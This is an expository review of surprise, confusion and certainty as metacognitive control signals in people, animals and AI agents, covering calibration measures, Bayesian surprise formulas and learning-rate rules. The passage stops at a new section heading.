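# Surprise, confusion and certainty as control signals in artificial agents

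## Monitoring, control and the three signals

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it in human memory since the 1960s, and researchers in reinforcement learning and language modelling have since built artificial agents that do something comparable. These agents compute metacognitive signals, which are quantities about their own processing rather than the task, and change how they work in response. For example, an agent might estimate how likely its answer is to be right and spend longer on the question if the estimate is low.

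Three signals recur across these fields. Surprise measures how far an observation departs from what the agent expected. An agent is confused when its evidence, beliefs or attempts conflict, or when it has stopped making progress. Certainty, or confidence, is the agent's estimate of the probability that its answer or decision is correct.

All three signals can arise in a single job for a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run tests. Suppose a developer asks it to repair a login error. The agent edits one function and estimates a 90% chance that the repair works. That estimate is its certainty, and the agent could use it to decide whether to submit the work at once or run the full test suite first. It runs the suite, and a test fails in the payments module, which the agent has not edited. The agent had expected a pass, so surprise is high. It could read the log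 for that failure first and record the failure for later. It then finds that the payments test fails with the edit in place, the login test fails without it, and the documentation is inconsistent with the code about what the function returns. Three more edits change nothing. This is confusion, and another edit of the same kind is unlikely to help. The agent could look for a hidden link between the two modules, or ask the developer which behaviour is correct.

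These controls help only if the signals are reliable. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agents sharing one underlying model estimated the chance of success at 72% before any code existed, 78% midway and 92% once the patch was complete. The patch failed, but a rule to submit anything above 90% would have let it through. Over 100 tasks, reviewing agents that ran on GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished patches an average 73% chance of success, but 35% of the patches worked.

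### Two levels

The standard description of such a system comes from psychology. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object level, which does the work of learning or remembering, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of that work. In their terms, monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions in the other direction. An instruction can start, continue or end an action, but it carries no information about the result, so the meta-level must also monitor the object level to steer it.

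The arrangement is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta-level. Nelson and Narens contrasted it with a mechanism that issues commands but gets no feedback, a spy who has information but no power to act, and two department heads of equal rank who compare notes.

In the coding agent, the edits and test runs belong to the object level. The meta-level maintains the estimate of success and decides whether to continue or stop. One neural network may fill both roles. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) treats a language model's attempts at a problem as the object level, and its self-assessments, together with a learned rule for using them, as the meta-level. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, argue that many reasoning systems generate an answer and then verify it, with no monitoring before generation begins. They propose a design that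 adds this monitoring but do not test it experimentally.

Monitoring can follow control. *Knowing by Doing* (Koriat, 2015) reviews research suggesting that people sometimes judge how well they know something from the effort they have just spent on it. More effort goes with lower confidence when the item requires it, but with higher confidence when the person chooses to try harder in pursuit of a goal. An agent's running time is therefore an ambiguous signal unless we know why it ran long.

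Nelson and Narens also sorted the judgments that people make about their own memory, and AI researchers have borrowed several of the names:

- A feeling of knowing is a judgment, before answering, of whether one will be able to answer. Nelson and Narens use the term both for the quick impression that precedes a search of memory and for the judgment that follows a failed one.
- A judgment of learning is a prediction, during or after study, of how well one will later remember something that one can recall now.
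- Retrospective confidence is a judgment, after answering, of whether the answer was right.

People's predictive judgments do not correlate highly with one another, which led Nelson and Narens to suspect that the judgments monitor somewhat different aspects of memory. An agent that is good at judging which questions it can answer will not necessarily be good at checking the answers it has given.

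### Telling the signals apart

Surprise, confusion and certainty are different signals, as a few cases show. They can look like one quantity because a hard problem tends to raise surprise and confusion and lower certainty.

An agent that tracked only its certainty would treat a coin toss and a disagreement between sources alike. Before a fair coin lands, the agent can only give heads a probability of 0.5. This is the lowest certainty possible with two options, but the case is not confusing, because none of the evidence conflicts and there is nothing to work out. If two reference works that were both reliable in the past give different dates for the same treaty, the agent may also give each date a probability of 0.5. This case is confusing as well as uncertain because the evidence conflicts, and a third source could settle the matter.

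Surprise depends on feedback. An agent that assigns 95% probability to a wrong answer is highly certain, and it isn't surprised until an observation contradicts that answer. An agent can also be surprised without being confused. A network timeout that occurs in one run in a thousand is surprising, but an agent that knows the rate can already explain it. Novelty measures how rarely the agent has encountered a state or input, regardless of what it expected, so a familiar test that suddenly fails can be surprising without being novel.

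Engineers can build the signals as separate components. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026), a small network computes a confidence score from the agent's hidden states (its internal activations). Another component predicts those hidden states at the next step, and the squared error of the prediction serves as surprise. This error measures how unexpected the agent's own internal changes are, and reflects outside events only indirectly.

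Surprise, confusion and certainty are named after human feelings. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, lists confusion, error and confidence among the feelings that guide human thought, and describes a dispute over whether such feelings involve conscious experience, as one side holds. Applied to artificial agents, the terms describe functions and imply nothing about felt experience. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, likewise note that metacognition can operate functionally in a language model and does not necessarily require consciousness. They also found no agreed definition of metacognition in the field. Many papers use the word for any reflection on an answer followed by revision, which need not involve a signal.

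### Four parts of a control loop

A control loop consists of a signal, a rule based on it, the action the rule triggers and the benefit of that action. Each part can fail while the others work. The coding agent may assign 92% confidence to a broken patch, or assign low confidence and submit the patch anyway. It may look for the bug and not find it, or try to repair a patch that was already correct.

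In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested these parts separately in four small open models. The models solved mathematics problems step by step and wrote a confidence figure after each step. A stronger model then located the first wrong step in each of the 2,017 flawed solutions. Stated confidence failed as a signal of error. Its average at the first wrong step was still between 95% and 99.9%, and it distinguished correct steps from wrong ones barely better than chance.

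Theron then overwrote the figure at the faulty step and let the model continue from there. The models corrected the error more often when the figure was 10% rather than 95%, by between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points, so they did respond to doubt when it was supplied. Their corrections were still unreliable. Even with an explicit instruction to rethink, the best correction rate was 38.5%. Introducing the same doubt at correct steps lowered the share of solved problems by up to 22.8 points.

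A signal that triggers doubt about an agent's steps helps only if enough of its alarms are right. Let *g* be the average gain from doubting a faulty step, *l* the average loss from doubting a sound one, and *q* the share of alarms raised on faulty steps. The alarms help on average only if *q* × *g* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *l*, which means that *q* must exceed *l* / (*g* + *l*). If the gain and the loss are equal, more than half of the alarms must be right. If the loss is twice the gain, more than two thirds must be right.

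Behaviour alone gives a less certain diagnosis. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) had 20 models answer questions and then choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by an average of 39 percentage points. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than nine answers in ten, although almost all were correct. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli reads this as consistent with monitoring that does not influence control, but a model with no usable signal would behave the same way. Telling the two apart takes an intervention such as Theron's.

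A control rule that rarely triggers can still be a good one. In another task, the models could ask for a hint but then received only half credit for a correct answer, and Sonnet answered 98.6% of the questions without asking. A hint can raise the expected score only when the chance of being right without it is below one half, so this high rate of direct answers is not in itself a fault.

### Uncertainty that thought can remove

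An agent cannot tell from a low certainty figure alone whether more work would raise it. Low certainty can come from epistemic uncertainty, which more data or thought could remove, as well as from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that nothing can remove.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If the options have probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Two equally likely options give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a 90–10 split between two options gives about 0.47. Low entropy means that the agent favours few options, but those options may still be wrong.

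Entropy also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Take one coin that the agent knows to be fair, and another that has either two heads or two tails, with even odds. The agent's prediction for the next toss is 50–50 in both cases, and the entropy is 1 bit in both. But one look at the second coin removes all the uncertainty about later tosses, and no amount of looking helps with the first. An agent that keeps several hypotheses in play can separate the two parts:

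total entropy = average entropy within each hypothesis + information that the outcome would give about which hypothesis is true

The first term on the right is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. The sum is 1 + 0 for the fair coin and 0 + 1 for the trick coin. Only the epistemic term gives the agent a reason to gather more evidence.

### Discrimination and calibration

Researchers evaluate a certainty signal by comparing it with which answers were right and wrong. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two properties. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has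 higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence, then averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

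Two sets of ten answers, six of them right in each, show how far the measures can diverge.

| | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.38 |

In set A, every answer falls into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the gap between them is zero. All 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied in confidence. In set B, the right answer has the higher confidence in all 24 pairs. The bin at 0.9 has an accuracy of 1 and a gap of 0.1, and the bin at 0.8 has an accuracy of 0 and a gap of 0.8. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

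Set B is far more useful for a control rule. Checking every answer below 0.85 catches all four errors and flags no correct answers, while no threshold is useful for set A. Set B does mislead anyone who takes its numbers at face value, since every answer with a stated 80% chance of being right is wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between poor calibration, which leads a user to misread a confidence score, and a total lack of discrimination, which makes the score uninformative.

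Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Relabelling 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0 gives set B an ECE of zero without changing its ranking. Kaddour and colleagues made a similar correction to the GPT-5.2-Codex reviews by fitting a curve from stated to actual success, and report that ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC stays at a weak 0.58 because a rising curve cannot change the order of the estimates.

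ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 0.8 and 0.9 shared a bin, set B would score 0.26. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) notes that AUROC is less sensitive to such choices. But AUROC varies with the model's accuracy on the task, so fair comparisons need models of similar accuracy. *System Switch* (2026) makes such a comparison between five models that answered between 54% and 60% of a set of questions correctly. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate models had the least informative confidence.

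## How people and animals use feelings of knowing and doubt

Psychologists tested whether metacognitive signals are informative, and whether people act on them, long before engineers built such signals into language models. Their experiments cover many of the decisions an artificial agent faces, such as how long to search or study, whether to look again and when to give up.

### Searching memory

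*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reported the first two experiments on the feeling of knowing, with 22 and 16 participants. People first tried to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. They then predicted whether they would recognise each answer they had failed to recall, and took a multiple-choice test. The predictions were fairly accurate. Hart thought the feeling was useful for managing a memory search, because a person who lacks it can stop searching for an answer that isn't there.

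Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, used the same design to measure how accurate the feeling is. They used the gamma correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when one ranking doesn't help predict the other. The feeling of knowing correlated with later recognition at 0.29 among 32 students and 0.28 among another 43. A gamma of 0.29 means that, excluding ties, ranking items by the feeling puts about 65% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

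They also timed each failed search. People searched slightly longer when they had a stronger feeling of knowing the answer (gammas of 0.17 and 0.12), but search time had no reliable relation to whether they could later recognise or relearn it. The link between search time and the feeling of knowing was substantial when people gave no answer, and absent or reversed when they guessed wrongly. The timings alone don't show whether the feeling prolonged the search or the long search produced the feeling.

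### Allocating study time

Learners who set their own pace usually spend longer on the items they find harder. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, cite a review that found this pattern in 35 of 46 published experimental conditions. A common explanation is the discrepancy-reduction model, which describes a feedback loop: the learner sets a target level of mastery, monitors progress and stops studying an item when it reaches the target.

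If people studied this way, the extra time should bring recall of hard items closer to that of easy ones. Koriat and colleagues tested this with 60 word pairs. Twenty students studied at their own pace, and each had a partner who saw every pair for that student's average time. The self-paced students gave hard pairs 7.0 seconds and easy pairs 3.8, yet the gap in recall between easy and hard pairs was about the same in both groups. Psychologists call it the labor-in-vain effect when extra study time brings so little benefit. The students' judgments were still informative, because they correctly predicted that they would recall fewer of the hard pairs.

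Time pressure reversed the pattern. In another of the experiments, students believed they had 15 minutes for 40 sets of six words. When all sets were worth the same points, they spent 13.5 seconds on easy sets, whose words shared a theme, and 9.5 seconds on hard ones. They seem to have judged each set quickly and given up on the unpromising ones. This fits a rival account, the region of proximal learning model, in which people stop studying an item when they sense they are making too little progress.

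### Looking again before deciding

Confidence usually rises and falls with accuracy, so a person who looks for more information when unsure may just be reacting to a hard task. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, separated confidence from accuracy. In one condition of their perceptual task the evidence was weak, and in the other it was stronger but more variable. They matched the conditions for accuracy, but people were less confident when the evidence was more variable. When 20 participants could see more evidence before answering, they chose to do so more often in the low-confidence condition. A preregistered replication with 50 people found the same result.

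However, the researchers manipulated variability and only measured confidence, so people might look again because a display is varied, without consulting their confidence. Researchers could test this with one of the existing tasks in which variability raises confidence, by checking whether people then look again less. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026), Rahnev reviews more than 50 studies in which confidence and accuracy diverge, and finds that raising the strength and variability of the evidence together usually makes people more confident. The lower confidence in the Desender experiments is an exception that nobody has fully explained.

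A follow-up study, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), asked 15 people whether eight coloured shapes were on average more red or more blue. Before giving a final answer, they could give up 1 point to see an easier version of the display. A correct final answer earned 5 points and an error lost 5, so the second look was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. This time confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of display, so the researchers controlled statistically for accuracy and response time. Confidence still predicted the choice to look again. A classifier trained to tell high from low confidence in brain recordings also predicted that choice.

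Besides low confidence, a sense of nearly knowing something can apparently prompt people to look it up, more than not knowing it at all. In *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour*, people tried to recall the names that went with faces and then chose which names to look up. They chose faces they had studied before more often than new ones, by 28 percentage points on average.

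### Animals that decline a test

Animals can't report their confidence, so researchers give them a way to avoid a test. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes the usual design, in which the animal can either attempt a problem for a large reward or opt out for a small, guaranteed one. Monkeys typically attempt the easy problems and learn, over many hundreds of trials, to opt out of the hard ones. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* reports that when monkeys sort stimuli by brightness or length, they decline the borderline cases, where they make most errors.

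Simple associative learning could explain why monkeys decline borderline stimuli. A monkey often goes unrewarded when it attempts them and does better when it declines. It could therefore learn to decline medium-bright squares as it might learn to press a lever, with no access to its own uncertainty. Proust describes computer simulations by Le Pelley (2012) in which such learning reproduced the animals' results as well as a metacognitive strategy did.

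Results from memory tests are harder to explain as responses to what is on the screen, because the screen doesn't show what a monkey remembers. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Hampton in which macaques saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from others. On some trials they could decline the test for a less preferred food. They declined more often after long delays, but they could have learned to do this from the delay alone. However, *Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes that they were also more accurate on tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. When they had the choice, they performed well even after long delays. A rule based only on the delay would not pick out the particular trials on which the monkey remembered the picture.

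In the second experiment, by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys picked out a picture they had seen earlier and then placed a bet. A high bet brought a large reward if the choice was right and nothing if it was wrong, while a low bet always brought a small reward. Betting high therefore brings more reward on average when the chance of being right is greater than the small reward divided by the large one. The monkeys bet high more often after correct choices than after errors.

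Other researchers checked whether the opt-out response carries over to new tasks and stimuli, or withheld all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials so that the animal could not learn from individual trials. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain the behaviour, but adds that none of the test designs entirely rules out non-metacognitive explanations. Proust also cites neural recordings from animals sorting odours, in which the firing of orbitofrontal cortex cells tracked confidence and was unrelated to recent rewards. Proust calls the animals' ability procedural metacognition, a skill of evaluating one's own performance that requires no beliefs about one's own mind. Human toddlers seem to have it too. At 20 months, they turn to a caregiver for help selectively, when they can't remember where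 a toy is.

### Where the feelings come from

Hart described the feeling of knowing as an indicator of what is in memory, like a fuel gauge. In *How do we know that we know?*, Koriat (1993) argued that people infer what they know from cues that arise as they think, usually without noticing that they do so, and that they have no direct access to what is in memory. This view is known as cue utilization.

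One cue for the feeling of knowing is how much comes to mind. A person who can't recall a name may still retrieve its first letter or a similar name, and the feeling gets stronger as more of this partial information comes to mind. In Koriat (1995), *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, this happens whether the information is right or wrong. The feeling predicts memory well only because most of what people retrieve is correct. On questions that bring mostly wrong information to mind, it can fail to predict memory, or a stronger feeling can even predict worse memory. Earlier studies disagree on whether the accuracy of partial information affects the feeling, as Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) note in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*.

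Familiar terms in a question can also raise the feeling of knowing. Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people arithmetic problems and asked them to decide very quickly whether to recall the answer or work it out. After seeing the same numbers many times, people tended to choose recall even when the operator had changed and they had never learned the answer.

The surroundings can have the same effect. In *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, people rated their feeling of knowing for items they had failed to recall, either in a setting the experimenters had made familiar beforehand or in a new one. The ratings averaged 45.0 in the familiar setting and 36.3 in the new one, but recognition was almost identical, at 40% and 39%. People also took slightly longer to give up on recall in the familiar setting, at 5.9 seconds compared with 5.3.

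Fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind or is taken in, is perhaps the most studied cue. Rahnev describes an experiment in which people were more confident of remembering words in a larger font, although font size had virtually no effect on recall. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), in *The Mismeasure of Memory*, ran three experiments in which items that were easier to retrieve at first were recalled less well later. People still predicted better recall for the items that were easier to retrieve.

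Fluency can also end thinking too early. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* (Richardson and Ball, 2024) discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, and people who feel no doubt about it have no reason to check. The correct answer is five cents. Some people feel that ten cents isn't quite right, and that doubt can prompt them to work the problem through.

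### Effort as a cue

If feelings come from cues, one cue can be a person's own effort. Rather than studying an item for longer because they judge it hard, as is usually assumed, people may learn that it is hard by noticing how long it takes. Koriat and colleagues compare this with William James's proposal that we are afraid because we run away.

People should then be less confident about an item when it demands more time, and more confident when they choose to give it more time. In the first experiment, 20 students studied word pairs at their own pace and rated their chance of recalling each one. Their ratings averaged 68% for pairs they had studied briefly and 44% for pairs they had studied longer. Study time was a valid cue, since about four months later the students recalled 10.9% of the briefly studied pairs and 3.9% of the others.

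Koriat and colleagues concede that they cannot easily rule out that a pair's apparent difficulty separately causes both the longer study time and the lower rating. But when they controlled for how hard other people had judged each pair to be, study time and the students' ratings were still negatively correlated (−0.24). With repeated study of the same list, the ratings also came to depend more on study time and less on judged difficulty.

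Both effects appeared together when some pairs were worth 3 points and others 1. Students spent longer on the valuable pairs (4.2 seconds against 3.5) and were more confident of recalling them (66.9% against 63.0%). Among pairs of equal value, they were less confident of recalling the ones they had spent longer on. People seem to consider why they spent effort before they draw conclusions from it. But the higher confidence in the valuable pairs was mistaken, since students recalled 69% of both kinds.

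### A target that falls with time

Slow answers may come with low confidence for another reason. In *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014), Ackerman proposed that people become less demanding as they work. The model has four steps:

1. A person starts a problem with a target level of confidence and a limit on the time they will spend.
2. As they work, their confidence in the best answer so far rises, quickly on an easy problem and slowly on a hard one.
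3. The target falls as time passes, so they become willing to accept a less certain answer.
4. They answer when their confidence meets the target, or stop when they reach the time limit.

Suppose the target starts at 90% and falls by half a point per second, while confidence starts at 40%. If confidence rises by 2 points per second, the person answers after 20 seconds, at 80% confidence. If it rises by only half a point per second, the person answers after 50 seconds, at 65%. With a fixed target of 90%, the person would answer after 25 and 100 seconds and be equally confident both times. A falling target therefore explains why slower answers are less confident, which a fixed target cannot do. This example uses straight lines for simplicity, but the model predicts a curved relation between confidence and time. Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov examined that relation in laboratory problems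 and real web searches in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*.

Ackerman accepts that effort works as a cue in simple tasks, such as memorising pairs of familiar words, but proposes that in complex tasks people gradually lower their target, the level of confidence at which they stop. If long effort itself lowers a person's confidence, the low confidence reflects the difficulty of the problem. But if the target has fallen, confidence may still have been rising when the person stopped, and more time could have improved the answer.

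The 2014 model handles hopeless problems poorly, because in it, someone whose confidence never rises continues until the target has fallen far enough or time runs out. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) adds a third stopping rule, a confidence criterion for giving up. Quitting early when success is unlikely saves time for more promising problems.

### Acting on fallible cues

People can use a cue, such as how quickly they reached an answer, in the same way whether or not it predicts accuracy. Koriat and colleagues gave 46 students two kinds of four-option visual puzzle. On the first kind, the students got 59% right, their quick answers were more often correct, and their confidence was a good guide to accuracy (gamma = 0.56). On the second kind, they got 24.5% right, about what guessing would give, and speed had no reliable relation to accuracy. Yet their confidence averaged 68%, almost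 the same as on the first kind, and they still trusted their quick answers more than their slow ones.

Misplaced confidence can also stop people from seeking the information that would correct it. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people given a little relevant knowledge were less likely to ask for more information before making a diagnosis than people given none (by 15 percentage points) or people given more knowledge (by 22 points).

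Even when a feeling is informative, a simpler measure may predict success better. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) found that a person's feeling of knowing predicted their memory less well than how difficult the question was for people in general. The human and animal evidence supports using such feelings to steer behaviour, provided that tests on the task at hand show that they predict success and add information beyond the question's known difficulty.

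## Surprise as a control on attention, learning and memory

An agent can respond to an unexpected event by examining it more closely, changing its predictions or storing a record of it. Researchers have studied these responses in people and built them into machines, but they use "surprise" for several different quantities. Some of these quantities rank the same events in opposite orders, so an agent's behaviour depends on which one it uses.

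### Measuring surprise

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 formulas for surprise and sorts them by what they measure: an error in prediction, a likely change in the environment, a change in the agent's beliefs, or a violated expectation adjusted for the agent's confidence. All of them assume an agent whose belief is a probability distribution over some hidden quantity, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. The agent uses this belief to predict the next observation, then revises the belief by Bayes' rule after seeing it. The belief before the observation is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior.

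Shannon surprise depends only on the probability that the agent gave to what happened:

Shannon surprise = −log P(observation)

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with probability 0.5 has 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability 0.01 has about 6.6 bits.

Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moves the belief. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

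Bayesian surprise = Σ posterior × log(posterior / prior)

The sum runs over every possible value of the hidden quantity, and becomes an integral if that quantity is continuous.

Bayes factor surprise is for environments that can change abruptly. It compares how well the observation fits the belief that the agent started with, before it had learned anything, and the belief it holds now:

Bayes factor surprise = P(observation, given the starting belief) / P(observation, given the current belief)

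A value above 1 is evidence that the environment has changed and that past observations no longer help predict new ones, while a value below 1 is evidence against a change.

Suppose two agents each predict that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5. The first has never seen the coin and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible, which is a Beta(1,1) distribution. The second has seen 49 heads and 49 tails, and its belief is a Beta(50,50) distribution, concentrated near 0.5. The coin then lands heads.

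| | Inexperienced agent, Beta(1,1) | Experienced agent, Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of heads after the toss | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| Shannon surprise | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.193 nats | 0.005 nats |
| Bayes factor surprise | 1 | 1 |

Nats are the units given by natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If θ is the coin's chance of heads, a head multiplies the density of either agent's belief by 2θ. Bayesian surprise is therefore the average of ln 2θ under the posterior, which is ln 2 − ½, or 0.193 nats, for the inexperienced agent. Shannon surprise is the same for both agents because it depends only on their predictions, which were identical. The Bayes factor is 1 because the starting belief also gave heads a probability of 0.5, so the head is no evidence that anything has changed.

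Authors measure the divergence in different directions. The formula above and *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) both measure the posterior's divergence from the prior. Modirshanechi and colleagues measure the prior's divergence from the posterior, which gives 0.307 nats for the inexperienced agent and leaves the experienced agent's value at about 0.005. Published values are comparable only if they use the same direction.

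Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016) argue in *Balancing New Against Old Information* that an unlikely event is surprising only to someone who expected something else. A driver who parks next to a green car with a 5 on its number plate has seen a very improbable combination, but had no expectations about the car. In another example, four candidates compete to become chief executive, and two colleagues each give candidate 2 a 25% chance. One colleague strongly favours candidate 1 to win, while the other has no favourite. If candidate 2 wins, the Shannon surprise is 2 bits for both, but the first colleague should be more surprised.

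Confidence-corrected surprise compares the agent's current belief with the belief a naive observer would form from the new observation alone. In the coin example, it is about 0.31 nats for the inexperienced agent and 1.59 nats for the experienced one, whereas Bayesian surprise is higher for the inexperienced agent. The experienced agent's higher value is odd, because a head is an ordinary event for an agent that knows the coin is close to fair. A high value can reflect the strength of the agent's belief more than how unusual the observation is.

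Modirshanechi and colleagues suspect that the brain computes at least one measure from each of their four groups and uses them for different functions. This is hard to test because many experiments cannot distinguish the measures. Shannon surprise and Bayes factor surprise always rise and fall together if the starting belief makes every possible observation equally likely, as it does in most of the experimental designs the researchers list.

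### Where people look

The best-known evidence that surprise guides attention comes from Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2009). They recorded people's eye movements as they watched video clips, and fed the same clips to a model of early vision. At each location, simulated neurons responded to features such as colour, brightness and motion. The model updated a belief about each neuron's activity as the video played, and the size of the update was the measure of surprise at that location.

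People directed 72% of their gaze shifts to locations with above-average Bayesian surprise, and the figure was 84% for locations that all the observers looked at simultaneously. Bayesian surprise measures more than movement, because a flickering patch stops being surprising as the model learns its pattern.

These figures show that the signal helps predict where people look, but not that people's brains compute it. Objects that suddenly appear or move get high surprise values in the model, and they could attract the eye for other reasons. The study also did not examine whether looking at surprising places helped viewers understand or remember what they saw.

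### How much to learn from an error

After a failed prediction, an agent has to decide how far to revise its beliefs. *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) distinguishes two reasons why a prediction can fail. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a predictor. If a weather forecast is right on about seven days out of ten, one wrong forecast is no reason to trust it less. Unexpected uncertainty arises when errors suggest that the rules have changed, as when a forecast that has been right for months is wrong four days in a row.

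Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain signals expected uncertainty with acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty with noradrenaline. The two signals interact in their model, so the less reliable a cue is known to be, the more failures it takes to conclude that the situation has changed. An agent that responded only to the size of its errors would revise its beliefs too readily in a noisy environment.

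Nassar and colleagues (2010) tested how people make this trade-off. Their participants predicted the next number in a sequence drawn at random around an average that occasionally jumped to a new value. A simple learner would use the delta rule:

new prediction = old prediction + α × error

The learning rate α is 0 if the learner ignores the latest number and 1 if the learner adopts it as the next prediction. In the researchers' model, α depends on the probability Ω that the average has just jumped and on *r*, roughly the number of observations since the last jump:

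α = Ω + (1 − Ω) / (*r* + 1)

After nine observations from a stable source, α is 0.1 if there is no sign of a jump, 0.55 if a jump is as likely as not, and 1 if a jump is certain. People broadly followed this pattern, learning more from errors that suggested a jump and less as a stable period went on, although individuals varied widely. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that people allowed for a possible jump when they interpreted a number they had just seen, but not when they predicted the next one.

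Liakoni and colleagues (2021) derived a more general rule that uses Bayes factor surprise. Let *p* be the probability that the environment changes before any given observation. Let *A* be the probability of the observation under the starting belief, and *B* its probability under the current belief. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a change has just occurred is

γ = *pA* / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*)

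Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − *p*)*B* leaves two quantities. One is *A*/*B*, which is the Bayes factor surprise *S*. The other is *m* = *p* / (1 − *p*), the odds of a change before the observation. The result is

γ = *mS* / (1 + *mS*)

The agent then mixes two beliefs. It gives weight γ to the belief it would hold if it discarded the past and learned only from this observation, and weight 1 − γ to the belief it gets by adding the observation to everything it already knew. Modirshanechi and colleagues proved that mixing the beliefs this way is exact Bayesian inference, including in tasks where the agent's actions influence what it observes.

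With *p* = 0.01, an *S* of 1 gives a γ of 0.01, because the observation is equally likely whether or not a change has occurred and so leaves the probability of a change as it was. An *S* of 100 gives a γ of about 0.50. γ reaches one half when *S* equals (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 if the chance of change is 1% but only 9 if it is 10%. The same event should therefore prompt a larger revision in an environment that changes often.

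Suppose an agent started from Beta(1,1) and now has the belief Beta(99,1) about a coin, so it gives tails a probability of 0.01. The probability of a change, *p*, is also 0.01. If the coin lands tails, *S* is 0.5/0.01 = 50 and γ is about 0.34. An agent that assumed the coin could not change would lower its estimate of the probability of heads from 0.99 to 0.98. This agent allows for a change, so it lowers the estimate to about 0.76. If the coin lands heads, γ is about 0.005 and the agent's belief hardly changes.

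The rule depends on a correct description of the environment. It treats a surprising observation as the possible start of a new regime, but it could also be a one-off. For example, a faulty sensor may return one absurd reading and then work normally. An agent that gives the bad reading half the weight makes its predictions worse. It needs a model that allows for outliers as well as changes.

The same ambiguity affects the evidence from pupils. Pupils dilate in response to surprise, and researchers often use their size as an indirect measure of noradrenaline activity. In a later experiment with the number task, Nassar and colleagues (2012) found that brief changes in pupil size tracked the probability of a jump, and that pupil size predicted how much people learned from each number. Altering pupil size by means unrelated to the task or the lighting also changed how much new numbers influenced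 people, which suggests that arousal helps to set the learning rate.

O'Reilly and colleagues (2013) reached a different result with a task that separated surprise from learning. Some improbable events called for new expectations, while others were one-offs that people could ignore. Surprise was associated with larger pupils soon after the event, but updating expectations was associated with smaller pupils later. The number task cannot separate the two effects because its most surprising observations are also the most informative. Pupil dilation is therefore a poor measure of learning unless the task makes clear whether a surprising event calls for new expectations.

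### Memory that changes as a model reads

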